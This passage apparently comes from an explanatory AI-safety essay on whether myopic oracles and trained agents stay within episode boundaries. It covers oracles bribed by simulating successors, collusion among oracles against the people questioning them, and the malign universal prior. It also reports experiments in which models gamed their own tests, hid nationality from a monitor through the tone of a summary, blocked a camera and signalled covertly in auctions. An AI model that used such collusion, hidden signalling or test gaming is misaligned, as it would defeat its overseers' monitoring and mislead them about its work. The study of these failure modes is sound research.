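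By Tuesday the hidden instructions have done nothing for the agent, because nobody read them. The agent has a reason to reward the oracle only if it follows a general policy of rewarding such answers, since that policy would have led the oracle to help it if people had read the answer. Wei Dai observed that the oracle can reason purely causally, since it writes an answer and an agent that later finds the answer rewards the oracle. But a future agent that followed causal decision theory (CDT) wouldn't reward the oracle, and an oracle that could predict this would have no reason to help.

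This arrangement can extend back through several oracles. If another oracle gave a two-day forecast on Sunday, the agent that the Monday oracle helped to create could reward it for bringing the date forward again. Each forecast has to cover the time when the next agent would appear, so a gap between forecasts breaks the chain. Limiting forecasts to a few minutes would also help prevent this, because an agent would have to take power and arrange the reward before they came due. On its own, the chain can only hasten the creation of a hostile agent that somebody was going to build anyway. One commenter doubted that this limit holds for two oracles running at the same time with independent erasures, since they might cooperate to bring about an agent that rewards them both.

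A myopic agent places no value on a benefit that a successor delivers after the episode's reward is final, however reliable the successor's promise is. Redwood Research mentions the speculative possibility that some AIs might help with a takeover because they expect future AIs to reward them afterwards, but it attributes this to AIs that care about later calendar time.

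## What if the agent may be a copy run by a more powerful agent?

A myopic agent cares only about reward in its current episode, so a successor agent can't get its help by promising a later reward. But with enough computation, the successor could rerun the myopic agent's program on the same inputs and choose the reward that this copy receives before its episode ends. A myopic agent that can't tell whether it is the original or a copy therefore has a reason to please whoever might be running it.

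The factory oracle would be easy to copy. Its only input was the engineer's question, so anyone with its program and the text of that question could recreate the episode using about as much computation as the original answer took. The copy would receive the same question and have no other memories.

### How likely must the simulation be?

Suppose a powerful agent wants the oracle to print a particular answer, such as that agent's own design. It gives a copy a reward of 1 for printing this answer and 0 for answering honestly. In reality, the engineer would score the honest answer at 0.8 and the compliant one at 0.7, perhaps because the compliant one also contains some useful advice. With these invented numbers, let q be the probability the oracle gives to being a copy. Its expected rewards are

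honest answer: 0.8(1 − q)

compliant answer: 0.7(1 − q) + q

Compliance earns more expected reward when q is greater than 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Causal decision theory gives the same result, because if the oracle is a copy, its answer causes the simulator to enter a reward of 1.

In general, if the oracle loses c by complying in reality and gains g by complying in the simulation, the threshold is c/(c + g). If the compliant answer were worthless to the engineer, the threshold would rise to 44%. If the oracle could hide its message in the last digits of a forecast and lose only 0.01, the threshold would fall to 1%. A hard maximum for the reward also matters, because a simulator that could offer 1,000 instead of 1 would lower the original threshold to about 0.01%.

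It is less clear how the oracle should calculate q. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that a powerful agent will run 1,000 copies of it, and that otherwise nobody will run any. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes several rival rules for such cases. Under generalised thirding, the oracle multiplies the probability of each possibility by the number of agents in it that share the oracle's situation. This gives a weight of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 to being a copy and 1 to being the original, so q is 10/11, or about 91%, and the oracle complies. Under generalised double halfing, the possibility with copies keeps its 1% probability, which the oracle divides among the 1,001 agents in it. Then q is just under 1%, and would stay below 1% even with a million copies, so the oracle answers honestly.

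The oracle also has to care about the simulated reward. A simulator can satisfy an objective about experiencing a reward, but not one about the company's real database or a fixed mathematical function. During training, the real reward and the experienced one always arrive together, so we can't tell from good training scores which one an agent has learned to care about.

### Not knowing which step, or whose action

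An agent can be unsure of its position in a sequence even without a simulator. In the variant of the button game from *Open Problems with Myopia*, the agent refrains from pressing the button once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. If it considers itself equally likely to be at any of T steps, that chance is (T − 1,000)/T, which exceeds 10% once T is above 1,111.

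Another example in the post is a prisoner's dilemma between two myopic agents, Alice and Bob. The game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions, so that each gets the reward for what the other tried to do. Each cell below gives Alice's reward, then Bob's.

| What they try to do | No swapping | 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | −1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
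| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

*Open Problems with Myopia* observes that swapping makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium. A stronger result also holds: with swapping, each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other tries to do. The original matrix is slightly unusual because an agent whose opponent defects gets −1 whether it cooperates or defects. If mutual defection gave each agent 0 instead, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defecting would be better if the chance of a swap was below one in three, and cooperating would be better above that.

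The post compares this with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Selfish people would then have a reason to look after everyone. Similarly, an agent unsure whether it is in training or already deployed might give up some reward now in case the deployed version would benefit.

The game with the STOP and DEFERENCE buttons is a weaker example. It is based on counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid the $100 after tails. Someone who has already seen tails gains nothing by paying, but people with a policy of paying do better on average.

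In the button version, the new agent choosing between STOP (1 point) and DEFERENCE (−1 point) may really be a simulation that its predecessor is using to decide whether to create it. Suppose it gives this a probability of q and values its own existence at v points. If it is in the test, pressing DEFERENCE leads to its creation, after which its real self presses DEFERENCE too, for a total of v − 1. Pressing STOP means that it never exists, which is worth 0. If it is already real, DEFERENCE leaves it 2 points worse off. It therefore defers when

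q > 2/(v + 1)

The threshold is 20% if v is 9, and the agent never defers if v is 1 or less. An agent that cares only about reward has a v of 0, since existing gives it only the chance to press a button, so the example works only for an agent that also wants to exist. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that an agent might defer partially if it gave up little by doing so.

### When two agents run the simulation together

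Caring only about reality protects an agent from a simulator's bribes, but simulations can still affect what it does. Kovarik and colleagues study agents that reason causally and care only about real payoffs. Two such agents play a prisoner's dilemma once, and a device shows them a simulation of themselves playing it before they choose.

The simulation device doesn't help if the simulated agents have no device of their own, because agents that see a simulation then know they are real. Their choices can't influence anyone else's, so they defect. Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents at every level the same device. Each attempt to run a further simulation succeeds with probability p, and the small chance of failure, such as 1%, eventually ends the chain. The deepest pair acts first, without having seen a simulation. The pair above watches them and then acts, and this continues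 up to the real pair, whose actions alone determine the payoffs.

Their main theorem is that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one in which each round counts p times as much as the round before. Any given strategies produce the same expected payoffs in both games. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. The chain contains exactly k simulations with probability p^k(1 − p), which is also the weight of round k + 1 in the repeated game.

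An agent that has to act can't tell whether another pair is watching it. Its probability of being real is 1 − p, or 1% if p is 0.99, however many simulations it has seen. Thirding and double halfing both give this probability, because the agent already knows how many simulations are below it, and only one pair in any chain has seen exactly that many.

Suppose both agents face the payoffs from the twin prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates until it sees a defection and defects from then on. An agent that has seen only cooperation gains 1 point by defecting if it is real. If it is in a simulation, its defection makes the real agents defect, and it loses 1 point. It therefore cooperates when p, the probability that it is in a simulation, is at least one half.

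The folk theorem for repeated games also applies here, by the same equivalence. If p is close enough to 1, the players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the payoff the others could hold it to. Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, one agent might have to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations it sees is divisible by 10.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma breaks down if everyone knows that the device can run at most, say, ten simulations. Agents that see ten simulations know they are real and defect. Those that see nine can predict this, so they have no reason to cooperate, and the same reasoning applies to those that see eight, seven and so on. A large but uncertain computing budget may therefore support more cooperation than a known one.

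Kovarik and colleagues expect agents to use such a device only by consent, which suggests that everyone who takes part will benefit. But their consent doesn't protect people outside the game. Two oracles that cared only about real rewards could in principle use the device to enforce a bargain against the people asking the questions.

The device also requires simulations that the agents can't distinguish from reality. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case where this should be easy. Alice and Bob each want to give money to a charity if the other does. They send programs to a trusted third party, who runs the chain of simulations and donates whatever the top-level programs choose. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so they can't tell which run is real. If the programs had to send the money through their owners' online bank accounts, the simulations would need a convincing copy of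 the banks' systems. An oracle that answers written questions is much closer to the first case.

### Simulators inside the universal prior

An agent could also assign probability to being in a simulation because of the way it makes predictions. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, is an idealised starting point for prediction that considers every computer program that could generate the data. A program of L bits gets a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor rejects programs that conflict with its observations and averages the predictions of the rest, using these weights.

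In a 2016 post, "What does the universal prior actually look like?", Paul Christiano argued that programs run by agents seeking influence might dominate this average. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A universe with simple laws takes few bits to describe. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, mentions Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules for turning cells on and off in a grid produce very complicated patterns.
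2. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent life may develop and spread through it.
3. Its inhabitants may realise that their universe is simple enough to carry weight in somebody else's predictions. They could then arrange parts of it to reproduce data that a predictor elsewhere is receiving.
4. They predict correctly until an important decision depends on them, and then give whichever prediction serves their aims.

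An ordinary explanation of a camera's data must specify the laws of physics and pick out one camera on one planet, which takes many bits. Simulators could narrow the search by concentrating on data that important decisions depend on. Christiano thought it plausible that such programs would start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the relevant weight. A billionth corresponds to only 30 bits, although the simulators must divide this weight among all the data they want to imitate.

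The oracle in the earlier example would comply even if it thought it was probably the original, because being a copy only has to be a tenth as likely as being the original. A single simulation program could have that much weight while being 3.3 bits longer than the program for the real world. Wei Dai won a prize from Cohen for an objection that was a version of this argument, about aliens who predict BoMAI's observations.

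In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen disagreed with Christiano, arguing that the inhabitants of a simulated universe can't see how the program turns their universe into output, because the instructions for writing output are separate from those that run the universe. In his example, each of 80 output instructions might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Even inhabitants who had worked out everything else would face 3^80 equally likely possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. They would also have good reason not to change the output. If somebody is running their universe only because its output matches some real data, changing the output could end their universe.

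Christiano answered that hardly any programs read out one particular camera on Earth either. The inhabitants could make signals that are much easier to pick out, such as star-sized patterns of matter or the highest-energy events in their universe. They could try many at once, though they would never find out whether any worked. He acknowledged that an ordinary camera has the advantage of existing earlier in history, when less is going on in the world, but he considered this minor.

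Cohen still thought that the inhabitants' guesses could be no better than the true probabilities, and that sensible agents wouldn't stake resources on a guess as though it were certain. Christiano replied that agents who wanted this kind of influence could always choose at random, so their best strategy would do at least as well. They were comparing the lengths of programs that nobody has written, and neither had a calculation to settle the question.

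In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) partly retracts his earlier scepticism. He had assumed that if a good predictor expects interference from simulators, it probably has good reason to. He now sees a flaw in the universal prior itself. The prior doesn't include the assumption that the predictor is part of the world, so data from the middle of a star would be as natural under it as data from a robot's camera. An ordinary program must use bits to specify that the data go to a decision-maker. For simulators who are interested only in decision-makers, most of this specification requires no extra bits.

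Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and provide enormous computing power. Its inhabitants would also have to care a lot about universes they can never reach, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. And real machines can only approximate the universal prior, and the approximation may not share its faults.

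nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) raises another doubt. To control the prior, simulators have to understand it well enough using less computing power than it would take to use it, and it isn't obvious that they can. A commenter replied that such gaps in computing power are very common, because one algorithm can solve the same problem far more efficiently than another.

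The doubt is weaker for a successor that reruns an earlier oracle, since the successor needs only the oracle's program and the question it was asked. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, considers the Solomonoff prior inessential anyway and replaces the argument with a more general one. An agent with good reason to think that somebody powerful is simulating it may act on that belief, whatever method it uses to make predictions.

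### Why run the copies after the choice?

Suppose the oracle answers on Monday and a powerful agent appears on Wednesday. Running copies of the oracle then takes resources and can't change the original's answer. An agent that follows CDT wouldn't run them, and an oracle that expected this would give little weight to being a copy. The simulator therefore needs to be committed to running the copies, just as the successors needed to be committed to giving the rewards they promised.

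The agent that runs the copies could commit to doing so before the oracle answers. If an existing agent builds a machine on Sunday that will run the copies on Wednesday, and the oracle knows about it, the machine can raise q in time to influence Monday's answer. An FDT agent might run the copies even if it had built nothing in advance, because a policy of doing so makes oracles more likely to comply. The oracle would still have to believe that the future agent will reason this way.

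If the simulator exists only because of the oracle's answer, causal reasoning can support whichever answer the oracle already expects to give. Suppose the oracle's successor will run one copy of it and reward that copy for compliance, but nobody will build the successor if the original answers honestly. If the oracle is sure that it and any copies always answer honestly, it can conclude that there are no copies. It must then be the original, so it does best to be honest. If it is sure that they always comply, it can conclude that there is one copy. It then has a 50% chance of being that copy, far above the 9% threshold, so it does best to comply.

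The resources needed for these simulations may not be much of an obstacle. Christiano imagines simulators that devote a tiny fraction of their resources to the project, or pursue it with only 1% probability, which would reduce their weight by less than 7 bits. Wei Dai, in a comment quoted by Wyeth, adds that they could stop each simulation once their intervention was over and reuse the computers for a new one. The new simulation would start from a history without interference, so a predictor that had never noticed any couldn't conclude that it was safe.

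One commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that the simulators would give up if agents refused to respond to them, since they simulate an agent only to influence it. Another objected that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can follow such a policy. To an agent with a corrupted prior, the simulators' threats look like ordinary facts about which actions bring reward. A CDT agent that wants reward in its current run would also have trouble continuing to refuse, because if it is a copy, it loses the reward by refusing.

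### Would rival simulators cancel out?

Different simulators may want different answers. Suppose the oracle thinks 20 simulators are equally likely to be running it, and each rewards only its own preferred answer. If q is the total probability of being in any of these simulations, then complying with one simulator earns a reward with probability q/20. Compliance pays only if

q/20 > 0.1(1 − q)

which raises the threshold from 9% to about 67%. But this protection disappears if the simulators agree on one answer. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that rivals would make such bargains early, to avoid wasting resources on competing. Wyeth is less sure that they could, since civilisations in separate universes may find it hard to reason about one another.

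Simulators could also reward honesty. An AI company that tests its own system in simulated episodes is already in a position to do this. Let a be the probability of being in a simulation that gives 1 for compliance and 0 for honesty, and b the probability of being in one that does the reverse. With the original rewards in reality, compliance pays when

a − b > 0.1(1 − a − b)

If a is 20%, the oracle answers honestly when b is 15% but complies when b is 10%. The opposing simulations only have to balance approximately, because the honest answer earns slightly more in reality. Wei Dai doubts that a predictor would simply assume they did. It would have strong reasons to work out which simulators were most likely and what they wanted.

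Ordinary training may not discourage an agent from thinking about simulators in this way. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* guessed that simulators would usually reward the same behaviour as training does. If so, training would rarely, if ever, penalise an agent for trying to please the simulators.

### Planning on the most probable world

BoMAI plans using only its most probable world-model, and *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that this might prevent problems caused by self-locating uncertainty. If such an agent gave a 20% probability to being in a simulation, it would ignore that possibility and answer honestly, whereas an agent that averages over its models would do what the more powerful agent running the simulation wants.

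One commenter pointed out that this method helps only if the agent thinks it probably isn't in a simulation. With two models and a 60% probability of being in a simulation, the agent still plans as though it were certainly in one, because the method has only raised the threshold for doing so from 9% to 50%. Someone defending the post conceded that the method doesn't help much, but maintained that uncertainty might still be undesirable in such an agent.

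The agent's choice also depends on how the probability is divided among models. Suppose the simulation hypotheses have 60% in total, spread evenly over 100 models, while one real-world model has the other 40%. The agent plans with the real-world model and answers honestly. But if 95% is spread evenly over 50 real-world models and one simulation model has the remaining 5%, the agent plans with the simulation model and complies, even though 5% is below the original 9% threshold. Planning with only the most probable model can therefore make the problem worse.

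### Can designers tell the agent where it is?

Armstrong recognised that uncertainty about position could undermine his attempts to stop oracles from cooperating. A CDT agent that doesn't know which oracle it is may look for the policy that would be best for all its copies, and so behave much like an FDT agent. He proposed specifying the oracle's position before it chooses anything. The designers would tell it that it is the oracle in a particular box, at a particular time, answering a particular question, and that it should act as though this were true even if it is false.

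A commenter asked what would make that box special, since if the oracle is a trained model, a distant superintelligence could have generated its current input and all its training data. Armstrong answered that the designers could describe two worlds to the oracle, an ordinary universe of stars and galaxies and a simulation inside another AI, and have it give the simulation a prior probability of zero. He admitted that this wouldn't work against a superintelligence able to simulate the whole reachable universe, but thought it would work against most.

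The commenter replied that this assumes designers can set the oracle's prior directly. If the designers instead train a large model to answer questions and put the instruction in the question, a simulator can copy the instruction along with everything else. The copy also reads that it is the real oracle in the real box, so the instruction can't help the oracle tell whether it is the copy. The simulator still rewards whichever answer it wants.

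Ordering the oracle to act as though the instruction were true doesn't solve this either. A reward-maximising agent follows an order only when doing so brings it more reward, and by assumption a copy gets more by pleasing the simulator. Designers would have to change the oracle's goal so that reward inside a simulation counted for nothing. That would require a definition of reality that the oracle could apply, and if the oracle learned the definition from data, the learning process would be open to the same manipulation.

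It is also not enough for an agent to be certain of its position, which *Open Problems with Myopia* describes as the ideal. A commenter on that post pointed out that an agent can be certain it is in a simulation. The agent would need to believe something closer to "I am on a planet where life arose naturally, and no outside intelligence arranged the people who built me". The commenter doubted that anyone can yet shape an AI system's beliefs that precisely.

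## Do learning algorithms produce agents that stop at the episode boundary?

Most of the agents discussed so far work out which action would bring them the most reward and then take it. A trained system instead gets its behaviour from a learning algorithm, which may never find an opportunity that an ideal agent would see at once, or may exploit one that the designers thought they had closed off.

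According to a comment in the forum thread *How do you even tell that an algorithm is optimizing something?*, most algorithms in use roughly converge to optimising the reward of each episode, and in most cases they fairly clearly don't optimise across episode boundaries. Experiments with very simple learners mostly support this for plain training, but also show that a small addition to the algorithm can change this behaviour.

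### Hidden and revealed incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learner will improve its score by changing the data it will receive. For example, a news site's recommender might be scored on how well it predicts which articles readers will click. It can raise its score by predicting more accurately or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

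Krueger and colleagues use four terms for such an incentive:

- It is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is revealed to a learner that would come to behave this way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is hidden from a learner that would not.
- A learner pursues it by actually behaving this way.

In these terms, BoMAI's sealed room removes the incentive to influence the outside world, whereas episodic training without a room may leave that incentive in place and rely on the algorithm to hide it.

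Good behaviour doesn't prove that an incentive is hidden from a learner, because the learner may lack the capacity or experience to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In the first problem, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at each step, and its loss is the mean squared error. Both numbers average 0, so the best prediction for the current step is 0 for each. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while that of y₁ is σ² when a hidden switch is on and 0 when it is off. The switch is off at the next step if the learner's current prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, and on otherwise.

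The learner can therefore make y₁ perfectly predictable by predicting y₂ slightly badly. Suppose σ² = 1. A learner that always predicts 0 has an expected total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, while one that always predicts just over 0.5 for y₂ has an expected error of about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25. Gradient descent on the current loss does not push the learner towards this strategy, because it adjusts the prediction for y₂ only according to the current error, which pulls the prediction towards 0 on average.

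The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move:

| | Cooperated last round | Defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | ½ | −½ |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1. If the next reward counts γ times as much as the current one, cooperating increases the agent's discounted total reward when γ is above ½. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which in effect makes each round its own episode. A myopic agent should then always defect, even though this earns it −½ per round and always cooperating would earn it 0. An agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

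### When learners fail the tests

Plain learners almost never failed. These used gradient descent in the prediction problem and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, in the prisoner's dilemma.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Only a learner's result on the last of the T steps counted toward its ranking. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, even though the loss and reward functions had not changed.

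In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Failure occurred only when the population was large enough and copying was frequent enough. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners, and frequent copying gives them more chances to spread.

One explanation is that an agent that cooperates early in the interval can benefit before it ends. But agents also failed when T was 1 and the algorithm evaluated them on a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploited a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round and so tends to have a higher reward.

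In one example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns ½, and the algorithm replaces another agent with a copy of it. In the next round the new defector earns ½, but the original one earns −½ because it has already defected once. If both defect again in the round after that, they each earn −½ while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the algorithm starts copying the cooperators instead.

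A superrational agent uses the same correlation in the button game, where its own choice is evidence about its predecessor's. The agents here don't reason, though. Each agent's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting.

Two further experiments distinguished between the explanations. In the first, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying step with an outer loop of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over the last T steps. The agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer time horizon caused the cooperation.

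The second used Q-learning without an outer loop. A Q-learner estimates the reward from each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −½. But while an agent mostly cooperates, it usually cooperates after an earlier cooperation, which earns 0, and while it mostly defects, it usually defects after an earlier defection, which earns −½. This can make the two estimates almost equal.

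In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, it cooperated in roughly 80–90% of rounds. This behavior persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, though they didn't prove that it would last indefinitely. The agent always learned to defect unless they gave it an unusual start, in which they fixed the previous move as cooperation and gave the agent an invented memory of defecting and earning −½.

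### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They run several instances of the environment with one learner in each, and after every step each learner moves to the next instance. A learner that cooperates then bears the loss itself, but the benefit goes to the next learner in that instance. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, no learner returns to an instance in time to benefit from its own earlier action.

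This reduced undesired behaviour to nearly the level of the plain learners in both tests, and none of the Q-learners kept cooperating most of the time. But with 10 learners and copying after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of a news site. There, showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster than plain training did, but it also changed the readership and its interests faster. It caused more change than plain training only when accuracy was above 60%, and less change below that, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

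Adding context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far the readers changed. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for this setting because the copies of the site develop differently, so the best recommendations for one copy may not be the best for another.

Context swapping also assumes that the copies don't influence one another. If a learner could build a successor agent that acted in all the copies, it could still benefit from the successor after moving. The method addresses what the algorithm selects for, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a superrational agent, which might cooperate because it expected similar agents to do the same in the copies it was about to enter.

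Developers already do something a little like population-based training when they try several training set-ups and keep the one that works best. They select among far fewer candidates, though, and it is unclear whether this selection is strong enough to produce the same effect.

It is also unclear what kind of agent such selection would produce. In a forum discussion of an AI that collects stamps, one commenter argued that the outer loop would only reinforce whatever behaviour had produced stamps in the past. Another replied that an agent that could plan would outperform one with fixed habits, because it could foresee results it had never experienced. An agent with fixed habits would therefore be unlikely to build a successor unless training had rewarded something similar, whereas a planner could think of it at the first opportunity.

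### What learners do in Newcomb's problem

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose reward depends on their overall policy as well as on the action they take. One example is a self-driving car that always drives cautiously. Other drivers learn this and cut in front of it, so it does worse than it would if they didn't know its habits.

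They analysed value-based learners, which include Q-learning. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner chooses between taking one box and taking two, after a predictor has examined its policy. Let p be the probability that the learner takes one box. In Bell and colleagues' version, the expected rewards are

one box: 10p

two boxes: 10p + 5

so the policy as a whole earns p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p. Always taking one box is best and earns 10. But for any fixed p, taking two boxes earns 5 more.

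Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that each action the agent takes is the best one given that it follows that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. The only ratifiable policy here is to always take two boxes, which earns 5 and is also what CDT recommends.

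The learner also has to keep trying both actions, or its estimate for the one it neglects can remain wrong. A learner that settled on one box early might keep earning 10 because it never found out that taking two boxes would earn more.

Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma has a similar structure. Under any fixed policy, defecting earns ½ more on average, so the theorem suggests that a Q-learner meeting its conditions could settle only on defection. The Q-learners that kept cooperating don't contradict this, because they never stopped choosing actions at random 10% of the time.

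If an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when the policy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. In the two-oracle game described earlier, honest and manipulative answers were both equilibria, so a value-based learner could in principle settle on either. But honest answers earned an oracle more until the other oracle sent manipulative ones about 45% of the time, so ordinary trial and error seems unlikely to lead oracles that start out honest into the bargain.

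Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent chooses between two cities and survives only if Death, who can predict its policy, has gone to the other one. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always favours the action with the higher estimated value can't do this, so it keeps switching between the cities. A learner whose probability of choosing each action changes more gradually with the estimates often did settle on the right mixture in a similar problem.

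Bell and colleagues didn't study policy-gradient methods, so their theorem doesn't cover language models trained with those methods. There is little direct evidence about these models. The 2026 post about Kimi reports that the model favoured causal decision theory more after reinforcement learning in twin prisoner's dilemmas.

### Oracles that learn from one another

A counterfactual oracle can learn only from episodes in which an erasure hides its answer. In a forum discussion, one commenter pointed out that several groups might build such oracles to forecast the same market, each with its own random erasures. When one oracle's answer was hidden, people could still read the other oracles' answers and act on them. Each oracle would then learn from a market that the others had influenced.

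The commenter worried that the oracles would eventually learn to make manipulative predictions, but didn't have a detailed model of how. Another participant vaguely agreed and asked for a specific example.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a fictional company that makes a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast, and otherwise 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose two oracles forecast its profit, and whenever one oracle's answer is hidden, people read the other's.

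The first oracle publishes 6, so the company makes 7.8, and the second oracle learns to forecast 7.8. When the second publishes 7.8 and the first's forecast is hidden, the company makes 8.88, so the first learns to forecast 8.88. The second then learns to forecast about 9.53. The forecasts keep rising towards 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling forecast that the counterfactual design is supposed to avoid.

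This happens without any bargain or commitment, and each oracle pursues only its current reward. As with the bargain between two oracles, designers could prevent it by using a single random event to hide every answer at once. That would be difficult if the oracles belonged to competing firms.

### Training for one step at a time

More recent experiments, mostly with language models, tested *MONA*, the method described earlier that trains each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval.

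The Google DeepMind team behind the method compared it with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

1. **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model receives a programming problem and writes ten tests for a solution. Another language model scores the tests for correctness. The first model then writes the solution, and its second reward depends on how many of its own tests the solution passes. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the whole problem. It earned a high reward but did badly on separate tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA it earned less reward and did better on the separate tests.

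2. **Assessing loans.** The model rewrites a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The team constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and the monitor rarely noticed. When the team changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

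3. **Blocking a camera.** An agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead uses one block to obstruct the camera and then pushes both into the hole. The MONA agent pushes in one block, as intended.

The loan experiment comes closest to the bargains in earlier sections, because the model's first output carries a hidden message to its second. To check whether the two steps were coordinating, the team repeated the experiment with a fixed model making the decisions. They concluded that ordinary training first produces a trick that needs little coordination, and later a better one in which both steps adapt to each other. But both steps belong to one episode, so training rewarded this coordination directly.

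### Where the one-step method stops working

An overseer who judges actions by their results can bring the problem back. In another version of the loan experiment, the team replaced the approval score with the result of a fixed model's loan decision. The MONA model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this helped the fixed model decide correctly. By the same logic, an overseer who tested a successor agent and rewarded its maker for the results would give the maker a reason to build it, even if the overseer didn't understand how the successor worked.

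MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within one step. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a solution that just listed the expected answer to each test, so the team penalized long code. They recommend making each step short enough that an agent can't do anything unacceptably dangerous in it, but admit that this may severely restrict a very capable system.

Optimising over fewer steps doesn't guarantee safer behaviour. In an example from the MONA paper, an agent that considers only the next reward gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The short-sighted agent does better by luck, and such an agent could also stumble into the first stage of a harmful plan. The paper considers this much less dangerous than deliberately searching for such a plan.

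In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, David Lindner, a researcher on the team, explained why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests. If its first reward had depended only on correctness, trivial tests would have scored as well as thorough ones. Training would then have favoured neither, and the choice would have depended on the model's existing tendencies. Lindner thought the model avoided trivial tests mainly because the language model scoring the tests probably also gave thorough ones higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness.

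Filan was sceptical that this would carry over to more important cases. Lindner replied that a human overseer would probably have a similar bias, because the first stage of a harmful plan usually looks strange for the task. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the plan, as long as they score that stage a little lower than honest work. That seems reasonable for trivial tests, but a successor agent disguised as an energy-management tool might look like excellent work.

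Filan also raised Richard Ngo's objection that the overseer's approval can itself reward long-term planning. Suppose an AI is writing a book and the overseer approves of the first paragraph because it seems likely to lead to a bestseller. The AI may then learn to plan for whatever future the overseer will imagine and like, even if the book is really propaganda.

### Cooperation between two agents

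The MONA team also tried to get separate agents to cooperate. Two agents competed in a series of auctions. In each auction, both agents had a limit on what they should pay, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and the price. Each had the higher limit in half of the auctions, so both could profit if the agent with the lower limit let the other win for a penny.

The team expected agents to learn this through ordinary training, because it took all the auctions in the episode into account. The agents found several ways to exchange information. Some openly stated their limits, while others hid the information in their first bid, for example by bidding 0.0001 if their limit was higher than usual and 0.01 if it was lower. Their rewards rose when they cooperated, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as agents trained with MONA did.

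The team blamed the training set-up, in which two agents learned at once over long episodes, and left the experiment out of the main paper. The experiment suggests that agents may not learn to keep making a profitable bargain even when it is available and they have tried it, though it doesn't show that agents can't learn to cooperate.

None of these experiments gave an agent the chance to create a more capable agent in return for reward. The learners changed their surroundings or sent hidden signals, which might be parts of such a plan, but an agent would also need to know how to design the successor and have some reason to expect that the successor would provide the reward.

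### Reward on this episode or on later ones

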